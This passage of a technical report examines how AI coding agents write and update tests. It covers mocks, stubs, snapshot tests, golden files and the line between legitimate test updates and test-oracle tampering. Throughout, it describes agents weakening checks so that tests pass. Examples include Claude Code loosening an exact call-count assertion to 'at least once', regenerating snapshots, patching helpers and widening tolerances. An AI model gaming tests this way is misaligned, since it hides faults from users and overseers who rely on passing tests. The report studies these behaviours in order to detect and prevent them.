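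Ma and Eisty compared these functions with their own reading of the requirement and with the library's actual behaviour. DeepSeek-V3, the most accurate model, agreed with the requirement on 89% of test cases and with the library on 86%. Three of the other four models also agreed slightly more often with the requirement. The gap could hardly have been large, because Ma and Eisty's own version agreed with the library 96% of the time. The pilot is better evidence of how often models misapply a requirement. All five models handled a rule about time zones perfectly but did badly on one that chose a number's type by counting its digits. The requirements also came from people who had already seen the fix.

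*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, gave coding agents detailed specifications of 165 command-line programs, but not the programs themselves, and asked for a complete test suite for each. It tested the suites on an average of 74 mutants per program, each built to break a single requirement. The agents separately wrote the programs from the same specifications.

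| Model | Mutation score | Tests that pass on the correct program | Reference tests passed by the agent's own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

The agents had no program to copy from, so their expected values were independent of the code, and the values were mostly right. But even the best suites missed almost half of the mutants, because the agents left too much untested. For example, one specification lets a search command take several files, and one mutant ignores the second file. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with only one file, so its suite missed the fault.

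Egashira and colleagues also gave GPT-5.6 Sol the correct program to run while it wrote its tests. The share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. So copying from a correct program makes expected values more accurate but does little to help an agent decide what to test.

These mutation scores cannot be compared with the 25% and 14% from the short programming tasks because the programs and faults are too different. The mutants are also deliberately narrow, with a single reference test killing 73% of them.

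The main difficulty in writing tests independently of the code is getting a good enough specification. The specifications in *TestSuiteBench* have a median length of about 5,600 words. An AI agent wrote them from the reference tests and revised them repeatedly to remove gaps and contradictions, so they describe the tested behaviour unusually well. When Egashira and colleagues instead gave GPT-5.6 Sol the developers' own documentation, on 30 programs where it was extensive, the model's mutation score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%. For small functions, a rough description may be enough. When Konstantinou and colleagues made the descriptions of simple tasks vaguer, tests written from them still detected 11 to 14 percentage points more faults than tests written with the code in view.

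Independent tests are also sometimes wrong. About 4% of Claude Opus 5's tests failed on the correct program. In a suite of 679 tests, the median size of the reference suites, that would mean about 26 false alarms, and somebody would have to check each one against the specification. Replacing the 26 expected values with the program's output is much quicker, but if any of those failures came from a real fault in the program, the test now enforces that fault.

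## Mocks and stubs that repeat the agent's assumptions

A test can take its expected value from the specification and still be tautological, because its test doubles may be based on the code under test. A stub may return what the code was written to handle rather than what the real dependency returns. A mock may check only that the code makes the calls it already makes. A double may also replace the code that the test is meant to check.

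### A stub in the wrong units

Suppose an agent has corrected the discount in the order-total example, so that an order of exactly 100 now qualifies. The function's last line still multiplies the total by `1 + tax_service.rate()`. That works only if the rate is a fraction, so an agent that reads it before writing the stub will naturally choose 0.20. But the shop's real tax service returns 20 for 20 per cent.

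| Step | With the stub | With the real service |
|---|---|---|
| Add the prices, 60 and 40 | 100 | 100 |
| Take off the 10% discount | 90 | 90 |
| Ask for the rate | 0.20 | 20 |
| Add 1 to the rate | 1.20 | 21 |
| Multiply | 108 | 1,890 |

The test that expects 108 passes because the function and the stub share the same wrong assumption. Tests with other prices would also pass if they used the same stub. Mutation testing wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the test would still fail whenever a planted fault changed the total.

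A stub that starts out correct can also become wrong. Hora and Robbes point out that a test with mocks gives assurance only if the mocks match the real implementation, and that it is hard to keep them matched as the real code changes. If the tax service switched from fractions to percentages, the test would still pass.

### Checks on the code's own calls

An agent can write mock assertions by reading a function line by line and adding a check for each call. Some older test generators, including Agitarone, did the same. Zhu and colleagues report that 31% of Agitarone's tests raised false alarms because they checked too many calls. Such tests fail when a programmer reorganises working code, and if one of the original calls was wrong, they also fail when someone corrects it.

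Human developers are more selective about which calls they check. Zhu and colleagues examined 4,652 tests with doubles in 11 popular Java projects. Of these tests, 41% checked calls to the doubles, but the checks covered only 9% of the calls the code made to them. Developers mostly checked calls that use an outside resource, change another component's state or notify another part of the program of an event.

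Checks like these catch faults that ordinary assertions miss. Zhu and colleagues took 240 tests that used both kinds of assertion, planted faults in the code, and ran each test with one kind removed. The mock assertions detected 1,557 faults, of which the ordinary assertions missed 782. One fault reversed a condition in the login filter of Hadoop, a data-processing system. As a result, a user whose login had failed received the message "Authentication required" instead of the actual reason. The filter sends this message straight to the user's browser and never returns it to the test, so only a check on the call could detect the change.

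*Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that asks a bank to authorise a charge. It may try up to three times, but only if the bank fails to answer. The stub makes the first request time out and the second succeed. Correct code stops there, but the faulty version asks a third time, although the bank has already approved the charge. Both versions return true, so the ordinary assertion passes on both. Only the mock assertion, which requires exactly two calls, fails on the faulty version.

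A tester can work out the number two in that example from the retry rule without reading the code, which isn't possible for the "once" in the order-total call test. A mock assertion is independent evidence when its author could have derived it from the requirements.

Sometimes a better stub makes the mock assertion unnecessary. If the tax stub returned an unusual rate, such as 0.07, the correct total would be 96.30. A version of the function with a hardcoded 20% rate would still return 108, and the test would fail.

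### Replacing part of the code under test

A test that replaces `order_total` itself is easy to recognise in a short example. It's harder to notice when the double replaces only part of the code. Suppose a programmer has moved the discount rule into a helper function called `discounted`, and an agent writes this test:

```python
from unittest.mock import patch

def test_order_total():
    with patch("shop.discounted", return_value=90):
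        assert order_total([60, 40], stub_tax()) == 108
```

Python's `patch` temporarily replaces a named function with a test double. Here the real `order_total` runs and the expected total is correct, so the test does check the tax step. But the test itself supplies the discounted price of 90, so it passes even if `discounted` gives no discount.

An agent could produce this test while trying to fix a failure. If the original test expects 108 and gets 120, patching the helper makes the test pass without changing the expected value. A reviewer who looks only for changed expected values would miss the patch.

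### How often agents add mocks

Hora and Robbes also looked for mocks in the 2025 commits described earlier, which came from Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories. Among commits that touched tests, agents added mocks more often than other contributors did.

| Repositories | Agents' test commits that add mocks | Other test commits that add mocks |
|---|---|---|
| All | 36% | 26% |
| 282 with 10 to 49 agent commits (median) | 27% | 24% |
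| 179 with 50 or more agent commits (median) | 36% | 28% |

The figures for all repositories partly reflect where agents work, since some kinds of software need more mocks than others. So Hora and Robbes also compared agents with other contributors inside the same repositories. They measured the difference with Cliff's delta, which is 0 when neither group tends to have higher values and 1 when every value in one group exceeds every value in the other. The difference was negligible (0.002) in repositories where agents did less of the work and small (0.252) where they did more.

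Hora and Robbes counted a commit as adding mocks if it added a new name containing "mock", "stub", "fake", "spy" or "dummy" to a test file, or used certain forms of `patch`. When they checked 100 of these commits by hand, 94 did add mocks. The method misses test doubles with other names, and it counts a commit with one mock the same as a commit with fifty. They left the question of whether the mocks were harmful or avoidable to later work, so their data doesn't distinguish a stub that wrongly returns 0.20 from one that correctly returns 20.

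Agents also seem to use a narrower range of test doubles. They added something named "fake" in 32% of the 496 repositories where they added any mocks, while other contributors did so in 57%. But the other contributors usually made more test commits in each repository, so they had more chances to use each kind of double.

Written instructions may reduce the number of mocks. The browser-use project's instructions for Anthropic's agent include the rule "Never mock anything in tests, always use real objects!!", with an exception for language models. Hora and Robbes found only five agent commits with mocks in that project, two of which seemed to fall outside the exception. Such instructions are fairly rare. About 112,000 files on GitHub hold a project's instructions for this agent. Some 102,000 of them mentioned tests, but only 13,000 mentioned mocks.

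### Rebuilding mocks that researchers removed

Ning and colleagues tested the quality of generated mocks directly. Their benchmark, MockBench, has 165 test suites from 25 open-source projects, 59 in Java and 106 in Python. They removed the test doubles, their preset responses and the mock assertions from each suite, but left the inputs and the ordinary assertions. Six language models and three coding agents then had to write the missing parts.

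The researchers deleted the real dependencies from the agents' workspace and cut off network access to imitate cases where a dependency is out of reach. All three agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the best comparison is with that model answering once on its own.

To score a suite's fidelity, a program breaks it into records and compares them with those of the reference suite. A stub's record has five fields: the object, the method, the arguments, the type of response and the value. For the tax stub, these would be the tax service, `rate`, no arguments, a returned value, and 0.20. A mock assertion's record has four: the object, the method, the arguments and a constraint such as the number of calls. Two records match only if every field agrees. Then:

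- precision = matching records / records in the generated suite
- recall = matching records / records in the reference suite
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reference has four stubs and an agent writes five, three of which match, precision is 60%, recall is 75% and F1 is about 67%.

| | DeepSeek alone | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Java:** tests that pass | 44.1% | 71.2% | 88.7% | 83.1% |
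| Recall of mock assertions | 61.2% | 59.8% | 54.0% | 45.7% |
| Interaction faults caught | 68.9% | 70.7% | 64.2% | 60.0% |
| **Python:** tests that pass | 86.5% | 79.2% | 96.0% | 82.8% |
| Recall of mock assertions | 71.8% | 46.5% | 36.6% | 42.8% |
| Interaction faults caught | 97.5% | 89.8% | 69.9% | 81.9% |

The agents' big advantage was getting Java tests to run. The Java compiler rejects a program with a wrong type or a missing import, and an agent can read the error and correct it. In Python, most tests ran on the first attempt, and two of the agents did worse than the model alone because they sometimes used up their five minutes without delivering anything. Nearly every suite the agents did deliver passed.

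This feedback didn't help the agents reproduce the reference mocks. An error message shows that a test failed, but rarely shows what the missing dependency would have returned. Extra time didn't help either. When Ning and colleagues raised the limit from five minutes to ten, more suites passed, but the average F1 for stubs fell from 69% to 62% in Java and from 49% to 47% in Python.

The return value was the hardest part of a stub to reproduce. In a separate trial on the Java suites, the researchers removed only the stubs. All three agents got every test to pass, but their F1 for returned values was only 0.50 to 0.64. Some mismatches were harmless, since a test may work equally well with a different value. Still, a passing test evidently does little to constrain what its stubs return, so an assumption like the 0.20 tax rate can easily go unnoticed.

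#### Faults in the calls

The interaction faults in the table are mistakes in how the code uses its dependencies. DeepSeek inserted them by duplicating a call, changing an argument, dropping a call, adding a forbidden call or swapping the order of two calls. Ning and colleagues kept a fault only if the faulty code passed every ordinary assertion and failed a mock assertion in the reference suite, so the reference suites catch all of these faults by design.

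In MyBatis, a database library, the reference test checked that the code called `getObject` and never called `wasNull`. A generated test checked only the call to `getObject`. It caught a fault that duplicated this call but missed one that added a call to `wasNull`.

The Python results are more reliable than the Java results because the comparison counts only suites that passed, and in Java fewer than half of DeepSeek's own suites passed. Those were probably the easier ones, which would inflate the model's results when it worked alone.

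#### Ten kinds of error

Ning and colleagues also had people examine test suites from DeepSeek and the three agents. They found ten kinds of error, all in suites that passed.

| Part | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Double | Missing | A real internal function of Click, a command-line library, runs during the test |
| Double | Real object used instead | The test for Apollo, a configuration system, creates a real configuration object |
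| Stub | Missing | A double has answers for two methods but none for `getUrl` |
| Stub | Same answer for every input | A double returns true for all applications when only one should qualify |
| Stub | Different content | A double returns a series of ones in place of realistic numbers with gaps |
| Mock assertion | Missing | Nothing checks that Hadoop's job summary asked for the job's status |
| Mock assertion | Arguments unchecked | The test checks that a call happened once, but not that it had no arguments |
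| Mock assertion | Number of calls unchecked | The test looks only at the latest call |
| Mock assertion | Order unchecked | Two commands may run in either order |
| Mock assertion | Waiting unchecked | The test checks that the code started a background task, but not that it waited for the result |

When the model worked alone, stub errors were the most common, appearing in about 70% of the faulty suites. Among the agents' faulty suites, 67% in Java and 82% in Python had errors in their mock assertions, most often a missing assertion. Ning and colleagues say they analyzed 660 suites, but the percentages seem to be based on far fewer. Every Java figure for the model alone is a multiple of one seventh, which suggests that group had only seven faulty suites.

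The researchers think agents weaken or drop strict checks to get a test to pass. They saw this in Zipkin, a system for tracing requests. The reference test requires exactly two calls to a method that looks up a database's version. Claude Code first wrote a check for one call, which failed, and then changed it to "at least once", which passed.

The looser check may be better, because it's hard to imagine a requirement that a program look up a version number exactly twice. The fidelity score doesn't distinguish a lost requirement from a lost implementation detail, and the reference suites check calls unusually thoroughly. Ning and colleagues raised the number of mock assertions in the Java suites from 61 to 126 and wrote the Python suites themselves. They also count it as an error to use a real configuration object instead of a test double, although many testers would prefer the real one.

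In an ordinary project, an agent could often open the tax service's code or call the service and see that it returns 20. The agent can't do this in MockBench because the dependencies are missing, so its count of stub errors is probably too high for dependencies in the same repository. The count is a better guide to stub errors for outside services that the agent can't reach.

### Keeping doubles in line with the real dependency

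The easiest safeguard is to build the mock from the real interface. Python's `create_autospec` does this for a class, and the resulting mock rejects calls to methods the class doesn't have or calls with the wrong number of arguments. A plain `Mock` accepts both. The test has to be able to import the real class, and `create_autospec` can miss attributes that the class creates only when it runs. It also doesn't check return values, so the mock could return a tax rate of either 0.20 or 20 without raising an error.

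A contract test does check them. It states what callers may rely on, and programmers run it against both the double and the real service:

```python
def check_rate(tax_service):
    assert 0 <= tax_service.rate() < 1

def test_stub_rate():
    check_rate(stub_tax())

def test_real_rate():
    check_rate(RealTaxService())
```

The stub returns 0.20 and passes the contract test, but the real service returns 20 and fails, which exposes the mismatch before any customer pays. Someone has to provide access to the real service, perhaps through a test account, and put up with slow runs and dropped connections. Teams may therefore run contract tests once a day instead of after every edit, so a mismatch can last for hours. The contract also has to be strict enough to reject 20, because if it required only a rate above zero, both values would pass.

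The dependency's owner can instead provide a fake, such as a small tax service that runs in memory and returns rates in the same form as the real one. The people who know that the service uses percentages then decide what the fake returns, and every caller can use it. But the owner has to maintain a second implementation and test it against the first, or the two will start to behave differently. Many outside services don't offer a fake.

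Recording a real dependency's responses avoids having to guess them. The cassettes described earlier do this for network traffic, though they become outdated when the service changes. *Mimicking Production Behavior with Generated Mocks* (Tiwari, Monperrus and Baudry, 2022) extends the idea to calls inside a program. The paper's tool, RICK, monitors selected Java methods while the program is in use. It records each method's inputs and result, along with the calls the method makes to other objects and what those calls return. RICK then generates tests whose stubs return the recorded values. Some of these tests check the method's result, while others check the arguments it passes in its calls, or the number and order of those calls.

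Tiwari and colleagues tried RICK on a route planner, a graph viewer and a PDF library. They chose what to do in each program themselves, for example searching for routes from their homes to their office. RICK generated 294 tests for 128 of the 212 methods it observed. On the unchanged programs, 154 of the tests passed, 57 failed at least one check, and 83 crashed before reaching a check. Many of the failures happened because RICK could not fully rebuild the recorded objects, some of which took up tens of megabytes. The researchers then planted 449 faults in methods that had at least one passing test, and the tests caught 210.

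Recording also requires a working dependency. Ning and colleagues cite an earlier study in which developers introduced mocks mostly because the real component was unreliable, unavailable or hard to set up.

RICK also has a more basic limitation: like the older test generators, it treats whatever the program did as correct. If it recorded `order_total` with the real tax service, the stub would correctly return 20, but the test would be fault-enforcing because it would expect the wrong total, 1,890. A programmer can avoid this by keeping the recorded tax rate and working out the total from the specification. The test would then expect 108, get 1,890 and fail.

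## Snapshots and golden files

A snapshot test takes seconds to write and can cover a whole web page, because nobody has to work out the expected result. A single command replaces that result with whatever the code returns now.

### The first run and the first failure

Here is a test of the order-total example, written in Jest, a JavaScript testing tool. `orderTotal` and `stubTax` are direct translations of the Python functions, including the bug that withholds the discount at exactly 100.

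```javascript
test('an order of 100 gets the discount', () => {
  expect(orderTotal([60, 40], stubTax())).toMatchSnapshot();
});
```

The test contains no expected value. On the first run, Jest calls the function, gets 120, and writes this line to a snapshot file:

```
exports[`an order of 100 gets the discount 1`] = `120`;
```

Jest has nothing to compare yet, so the test passes. The table follows the test through three more runs.

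| Run | Stored value | Code returns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run, faulty code | None | 120 | Pass; Jest stores 120 |
| Second run, same code | 120 | 120 | Pass |
| After somebody corrects the discount | 120 | 108 | Fail |
| Again, with `--updateSnapshot` | 120, replaced by 108 | 108 | Pass |

According to Jest's guide, a failure like the third one means either that the code has a bug or that its behaviour has changed on purpose and the snapshot needs updating. Here, updating the snapshot is right. But if the file already held 108 and a later edit brought the bug back, the failure would show the same two numbers swapped, and the same command would make the test pass.

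The tools for other languages work much the same way. With testthat in R, the user is supposed to run `snapshot_accept` if the change was deliberate and fix the bug otherwise.

Jest's update command re-records every failing snapshot in the run. If a new receipt heading breaks forty snapshots and an accidental bug breaks one more, the command re-records all forty-one. According to Jest's guide, developers should fix such a bug before updating, but they can do this only if they have noticed it. They can also limit the update to tests whose names match a pattern, or step through the failures one at a time in an interactive mode.

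An inline snapshot keeps the stored value in the test file itself. The programmer writes `toMatchInlineSnapshot()` with empty brackets, and Jest fills them in:

```javascript
expect(orderTotal([60, 40], stubTax())).toMatchInlineSnapshot(`120`);
```

The update command rewrites inline values too, but a reviewer sees the number right under the test's name. Jest's guide recommends names that describe the expected content, and in this test the name is the only part that comes from the specification. Someone who reads "gets the discount" directly above 120 might notice the fault, though this becomes less likely as snapshots grow. *Understanding Snapshot Testing in Practice* (Cruz, 2024) recommends moving large inline snapshots to a separate file to keep the tests readable, but this also separates the value from the name.

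Some output, such as dates and random order numbers, changes on every run. For these fields Jest can store a type instead of a value, so that any date or any number will match. If somebody applied this to an order's `total` field, the test would accept 108, 120 or any other number.

### Deleted snapshots and build servers

Fujita and colleagues explain that the first time a snapshot test runs, Jest only stores the output and verifies nothing. Deleting the snapshot file makes the next run count as a first run. The result is the same as with the update command, but a search of an agent's logs for `--updateSnapshot` would miss the deletion. *Snapshot testing only*, a 2020 note from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, describes deleting and regenerating snapshots as a bad practice that spreads when teams have no other kind of test.

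Many projects also test each proposed change on a continuous-integration server, using a fresh copy of the project. Since version 20, Jest hasn't written new snapshots there unless somebody explicitly asks for it. With the `--ci` option, Jest fails a test that has no stored snapshot, though the same test would pass on a programmer's own machine.

The rule confused people at first. Jest maintainer cpojer (2017) introduced it in a pull request, where a user complained that tests on the server now failed because Jest would not write a new snapshot. The user had tried adding the update flag. The maintainer replied that the user apparently wasn't saving the snapshots in the project and was therefore using them wrongly. Without saved snapshots, every server run had been a first run, so those tests had never compared their output with anything.

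Cruz recommends never updating snapshots on a CI server and setting `--ci` explicitly, although recent versions of Jest can usually detect such a server. Both measures are sensible, but they protect only against missing snapshots and updates made on the server. An agent can still regenerate the snapshot file in its own workspace and commit it with the code. The test then passes on the server because the snapshot matches the output.

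### Golden files with a tolerance

Scientific programs often can't use exact comparison, because computers round decimal numbers. In most programming languages, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A different processor or compiler (the program that translates source code for a machine) may add numbers in a different order, so the last digits differ even though nothing is wrong.

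Wilfong, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Testing and benchmarking emerging supercomputers via the MFC flow solver*, describe how a program that simulates fluid flow deals with this. Its suite has more than 500 cases, each with a golden file of simulation output and a second file that records the hardware and build settings behind it. The `--generate` option creates both. Later runs compare new numbers with the stored ones by two measures:

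- absolute error = |new − stored|
- relative error = |new − stored| / |stored|

The test reports a problem if an error exceeds a threshold, which is 10⁻¹² by default. The two sums above differ by about 10⁻¹⁶, well below the threshold.

A tolerance gives an agent another way to make a test pass. The relative error between 108 and 120 is about 0.11, so a test with a relative tolerance of 0.12 would accept the undiscounted total. The agent would only need to change one number in the test settings, not the code or the golden file.

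The flow solver's tests have exposed at least 15 compiler and system bugs. Golden files are well suited to finding such bugs. If the stored numbers came from a different machine, a fault in the test machine's compiler cannot have affected them. The same files are much weaker evidence that the solver's own equations are correct. If an equation was wrong when a developer generated the file, every machine will reproduce the mistake. Wilfong and colleagues describe golden files as previously validated solutions, but `--generate` only records output, so someone has to validate it separately.

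They also provide a narrower update command, `--add-new-variables`, which lets a developer add quantities to a test's golden file without accepting new values for the ones already there. Jest's update command doesn't distinguish between adding new values and changing existing ones.

### Recorded network responses

A cassette, the file in which VCR.py stores network traffic, differs from a snapshot in that its recorded answers come from somebody else's server. Even after the discount is fixed, the test that expects 108 still fails with a cassette from the shop's tax service, because the recorded rate is 20, not 0.20.

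Re-recording is also less dangerous than regenerating a snapshot, because the new answers come from the server. The risk is that someone edits the cassette by hand. It is a text file, and changing 20 to 0.20 makes the test pass while removing the only evidence of the mistake. An agent without network access can't re-record, so if it needs a cassette, it has to write the server's answers itself. The result is an ordinary stub, with all the problems of the previous section, in a file that looks like a recording.

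The requests in a cassette do come from the code under test. By default, VCR.py matches a new request to a recorded one by method and address and ignores the body, the part that carries the data. Suppose the shop's code sends a payment server the total to charge. If a later bug changes that total from 108 to 120, VCR.py still plays back the recorded approval, and a test that checks only for the approval passes.

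Willison, a programmer who writes about coding agents, noted in January 2026 that their training data contains plenty of Python tests with snapshots and simulated web servers. He also finds that agents follow a project's existing test patterns without prompting, and that the new tests tend to match the old ones in quality. If so, a project full of huge, unread snapshots will probably get more of them.

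### What snapshot tests catch

The case for snapshots is that they detect changes nobody thought to test for. An ordinary assertion covers one value that its author chose, while a snapshot of a whole receipt also covers the address, the currency symbol and the order of the lines without extra work for the author.

Fujita and colleagues measured how much this adds. Of 13,256 popular JavaScript projects, 1,355 used Jest and 340 of those used its snapshots. Wherever the tools worked, the researchers ran each project's snapshot tests and other tests separately and together. The table gives the medians.

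| | Snapshot tests only | Other tests only | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage (249 projects) | 59.6% | 69.9% | 86.7% |
| Mutation score (51 projects) | 22.2% | 28.8% | 36.5% |
| Mutation score in covered code (51 projects) | 52.2% | 52.8% | 68.4% |

Suites with snapshots detected about 1.3 times as many planted faults as the same suites without them. The snapshot tests and the other tests mostly ran the same code but caught different faults in it. In the median project, snapshot tests alone caught 9.5% of the faults, the other tests alone caught 9.9%, and both caught 12.4%.

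Snapshots seemed poor at catching arithmetic faults, which would matter for a function like `order_total`. They detected a median of 1.5% of these faults, compared with 31.6% for the other tests. But a typical project had only five such faults, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

These results support using snapshots to detect changes, but they don't show that any stored output was correct. Coverage doesn't depend on the stored values, and the mutation tool starts only when every test passes, so it treats the stored output as correct. A project that had stored 120 would score about as well as one that had stored 108.

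Developers value snapshots for similar reasons. Fujita and colleagues invited 1,159 people who had edited snapshot tests to a survey and analysed 60 replies, most from programmers with over ten years' experience. Of the 60 respondents, 53.3% mentioned that the tests are easy to write and 28.3% mentioned preventing regressions. One explained that a programmer might test output x because it should change along with y, but that only a snapshot would reveal that z had also changed.

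### Who reads the difference

That benefit depends on somebody looking at z. A snapshot test reports every change in the output, so a person has to decide whether each change was wanted. If nobody reads the difference before running the update command, the test doesn't prevent unwanted changes from being accepted.

Cruz reviewed what practitioners write about snapshot testing, using 50 relevant documents from the first hundred of about 18,600 web search results. Most were posts by experienced developers. Ease of use was again the main attraction, mentioned in 54% of the documents. The most common complaint, in 28%, was fragility, since even a harmless change to the output makes the test fail. Several writers linked this to updating snapshots blindly, and one observed that it is very easy to update a snapshot without understanding why the test failed. The most frequent advice was to look at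 snapshots during code review (26%) and to treat them as code (22%).

*An Empirical Study on the Use of Snapshot Testing* (Fujita, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2023) examined 569 projects and found that 8.2% of commits updated snapshot files. These updates often came with changes to the program's code, as we would expect whether developers maintained the snapshots carefully or regenerated them carelessly. Each update was an opportunity for a mistake, but the 8.2% figure doesn't show how many mistakes were made.

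In the 2026 survey, the most common problem, named by 28.3% of the developers, was that large results are hard to review or interpret. Another 21.7% complained of false alarms, and 16.7% said it was easy to overlook a real issue and update the snapshot by accident. One wrote that large snapshots end up "ignored or updated without thought". Yet 26.7% listed being able to check results easily as an advantage. Both groups could be right, because a difference of three lines is much easier to read than one of several hundred.

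The survey had a response rate of about 5%, and only 45 of the 60 developers gave a usable answer about problems. The percentages are shares of developers who mentioned a problem when asked an open question, so they probably understate how many have experienced it. They don't measure how often developers accept a wrong snapshot.

Server logs don't measure it either. Cruz collected 21,910 test runs from 260 projects, of which 6,402 failed. Snapshot tests caused 1,129 of the failures, or about 18%. The thesis gives the figure as 5%, which is the share of all runs. Cruz had expected more, given the complaints about fragility, and suggests that developers may deal with snapshot failures on their own machines before they submit the code. In that case, the logs would not show whether they fixed the code or regenerated the snapshot.

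### When an agent regenerates the snapshot

An agent usually makes this decision while trying to get the suite to pass. The programmer who would once have seen the failure may now see only the finished change, with the new snapshot among the edited files and every test passing.

In the earlier example of a risky rewrite, code that passed the snapshot test was still 80% likely to be correct. If the agent regenerates the snapshot after every failure, every rewrite passes, and the code is only 72% likely to be correct. If someone reads the differences and rejects half of the changed outputs, code that passes is about 76% likely to be correct.

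*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines 1,262 attempts by coding agents to make programs faster. When OpenAI's Codex adapted existing tests to its changes in these attempts, it mostly regenerated snapshots, many of them in Mochi, a programming language. In pull request 2754, Codex changed the code and six golden files together. In most programs, this would be a warning sign, because a change meant only to improve speed should leave the output alone. A compiler is an exception because its output is code, which a better optimisation can properly change, so the list of edited files doesn't show whether the new output is correct.

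In the same study, the people running the agents merged 306 of the agents' fixes themselves, 209 of them within an hour, and 97% of those quick merges had no written comment from a person. Some of these people may have read the changes carefully and had nothing to add. But one fix to an audio library, merged after four minutes, was meant to save work by reusing stored data, and it never stored the data.

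Agents can also update expected output correctly. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026) describes a 12-line change to jsoup, a Java library for web pages, that called for updates to five tests. Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode each repaired the three tests that failed, putting the correct new HTML in the expected values. None of them changed a fourth test that was outdated but still passed. Codex's run ended once all tests passed and enough of the code was covered. Test failures determined which expectations the agents looked at, and an outdated expectation that still matches the output doesn't cause a failure.

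Some tools include this kind of update in their instructions. Google's repair agent has attempted to fix failing tests in 781,874 code changes by 36,479 developers. Its prompt, printed in *Catching Developers in the Flow* (2026), includes an instruction to pay close attention to the differences in the error log, and gives updating the tests' expected values from those differences as a possible fix. Such an update copies the code's own output into the test. This is the right repair if the developer meant to change the behaviour, but otherwise it produces a fault-enforcing test.

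Forbidding such updates would cause a different mistake. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) reports that engineers often told the developers of another repair agent that it had undone a deliberate change to the code when it should have updated the test. The paper concludes that there is no way to know in advance whether a failing test calls for a change to the code or to the test. Somebody therefore has to compare the new snapshot output with what the task required.

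#### Instructions to agents

Several projects have written rules for reviewing changed snapshots, but they differ on when the review should happen. In Oxc, a set of JavaScript tools, changed output first goes into a separate file marked as pending. Under Oxc's instructions, the agent should read that file, accept the change only if it is correct, and not "blindly accept all changes". For work on its own agent, OpenAI requires a snapshot test for any change that users can see, and the Codex *docs* place the review and acceptance of snapshots in the pull request.

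The instructions for Ruff, a tool that checks Python code, have the agent accept snapshots before reviewing them. The recommended test command accepts all new snapshots automatically and keeps going when one doesn't match. The agent must always review the added or changed snapshots afterwards. According to the commit that introduced these settings, they let the agent read the changes in the existing files instead of going through a separate review step. Another version of the instructions just tells the agent to accept the snapshots after running the tests. For human contributors, the guide from Astral, the company behind Ruff, instead recommends going through snapshot updates interactively.

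Ruff's method is convenient and loses no information, since the project's history keeps the old snapshots for comparison. But if the agent skips reading the new snapshots, there is no record of the omission. Under Oxc's method, an unread snapshot remains as a pending file. Neither project's instructions include data on how reliably agents follow them.

An agent might review a two-thousand-line diff better than a person because it can read every line, which few reviewers will do, and it may well spot a missing currency symbol on line 1,400. It still needs something other than the code to compare the output with. An agent that has misread "at least 100" as "more than 100" will expect the new total of 120 and accept it.

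No study has measured how often agents regenerate a snapshot that they should have left alone. The research on agents that tamper with tests, discussed in the next section, covers broader kinds of edit. A direct measurement would need to check whether the task called for the new output in each regenerated snapshot. The easiest place to start would be tasks that shouldn't change the output, such as reorganising code, because almost any snapshot regenerated during them is either a mistake or a correction that nobody asked for.

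## Legitimate test updates and test-oracle tampering

Suppose an agent changes the expected total in the order-total test from 108 to 120. The edit is correct if the shop has just decided to give the discount only on orders above 100, but it hides a fault if the shop has made no such decision. The changed line is identical in both cases, so a reviewer needs other evidence to judge it.

### What makes an edit legitimate

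In most cases, four questions separate a legitimate test update from tampering. Did the requirement change? Does the old expectation still hold under the current requirements? Did the agent have permission to edit the test? Did it disclose the edit?

Here is how they apply to three edits.

- **A renamed field.** The function returns a record with a field called `total`, and the task is to rename it `amount_due`. A test that reads `total` fails, and the agent updates the name.
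- **A rounding change nobody asked for.** The task is to make the function faster. The agent's new version rounds to whole numbers, so an order of 65.50 comes to 79 with tax and not 78.60. The agent changes the expected value to 79.
- **A test that was wrong from the start.** The project contains the test that expects 120. The agent corrects the discount, the function returns 108, and the agent changes the expected value to match.

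| | Renamed field | Rounding | Wrong from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the requirement change? | Yes | No | No |
| Would the old expectation still hold? | The amount would, the name wouldn't | Yes | No, and it never did |
| Did the agent have permission? | The task implies it | Not to change what customers pay | Depends on the instructions |
| Does disclosure matter? | A little, since the user expects the edit | Yes, but it doesn't make the edit right | Yes, since the user trusts the test |
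| Correct action | Change the name only | Restore the code | Change 120 to 108, or report the test if edits are forbidden |

An edit to a test's expected result is correct if the old expectation does not hold. Asking whether the requirement changed is usually a quicker way to get the same answer, but it fails when the test was wrong from the start. Permission and disclosure concern the agent's conduct, which is separate from correctness. An agent can break a rule by making a correct edit, or honestly report a wrong one. The report is still useful, because a note that the new version rounds to whole numbers gives the shop a chance to object.

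The questions apply to each changed value, not to a whole commit. If the agent renamed the field and changed 108 to 120 in the same edit, only the new name would be legitimate. The questions also apply to fixtures and stubs. Changing the tax stub's rate from 0.20 to 20 is correct if the real service returns 20, even though the shop's own rules haven't changed.

### The same edit for different reasons

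One agent misreads "at least 100" as "more than 100" and, in good faith, changes the test's expected value from 108 to 120. Another understands the rule but can't find the bug, so it makes the same change to get the test to pass. Both agents leave identical files, and the customer overpays in both cases.

When NIST, the US standards agency, looks for cheating in evaluations, it doesn't consider whether a model understood that it was breaking the rules, because an unintended solution spoils the measurement either way. NIST treats a model's willingness to violate the spirit of its instructions as a separate, important issue. That willingness matters when deciding whether to give an agent more work, since a clearer specification may prevent a misreading but won't necessarily stop a deliberate shortcut.

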